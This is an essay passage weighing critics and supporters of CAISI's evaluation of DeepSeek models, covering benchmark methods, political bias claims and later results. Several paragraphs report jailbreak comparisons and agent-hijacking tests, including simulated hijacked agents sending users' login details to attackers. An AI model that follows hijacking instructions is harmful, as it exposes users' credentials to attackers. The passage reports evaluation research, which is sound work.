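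Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the report a political "hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored models, and so has an interest in the dispute too. The essay's main objections vary in strength:

- **The report shows no backdoors or spying in the weights.** This is correct, and running the weights locally does avoid sending prompts to DeepSeek. It doesn't prevent hijacking, however. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent users' login details to attackers, which could happen wherever the model runs.
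- **CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models.** This is wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss. But it left out Llama, which Cisco had found almost as easy to jailbreak as R1.
- **Some of the benchmarks are private.** Outsiders can't repeat those tests, which is a real weakness. Keeping them private also stops developers from training models on the questions.
- **CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias.** This is a fair criticism of the political results. It doesn't affect the results on jailbreaks and hijacking.

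Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, criticized how CAISI measured ability. They found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own on three knowledge and reasoning tests but much lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. They blamed the gap on a weak harness (the software that lets a model use tools). A weak harness could make DeepSeek's model look less capable than it is, but it is not evidence of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

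Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, raise a related objection to CAISI's 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4, which put the model about eight months behind the leading US models. They attribute much of the gap to three benchmarks, one of them private and another only partly run on V4. An index from the research group Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months. Lambert believes closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

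Chinese critics have objected more to Washington's general approach than to CAISI's methods. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Centre of International Security and Strategy, wrote that American beliefs about China's AI rise, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly lead policymakers to treat competition as a matter of national security. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes the remark, which was about a US committee report on distillation, not the DeepSeek evaluation.

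CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research institute, found that foreign evaluations emphasise advanced risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. But *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has also identified serious risks in Chinese models, which makes such findings harder to dismiss as American politics. CAICT published most of those results without naming the models, so readers can't use them to confirm CAISI's figures.

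Supporters of the evaluation have mostly used its conclusions without defending its methods. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies told Axios (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) that it confirmed long-standing warnings, and compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". The policy institute FDD (2025) cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason to broaden export controls and enforce them better.

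CAISI later published results favorable to Chinese models, which gives some reason to trust its measurements despite the political language. An agency that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish them. CAISI reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 found the model more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model in the comparison.

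CAISI's methods support advising a company not to run R1-0528 without filters or let it act on emails from strangers. They don't support Lutnick's broader claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, because CAISI tested particular models and didn't test whether a model's country of origin makes it unsafe.
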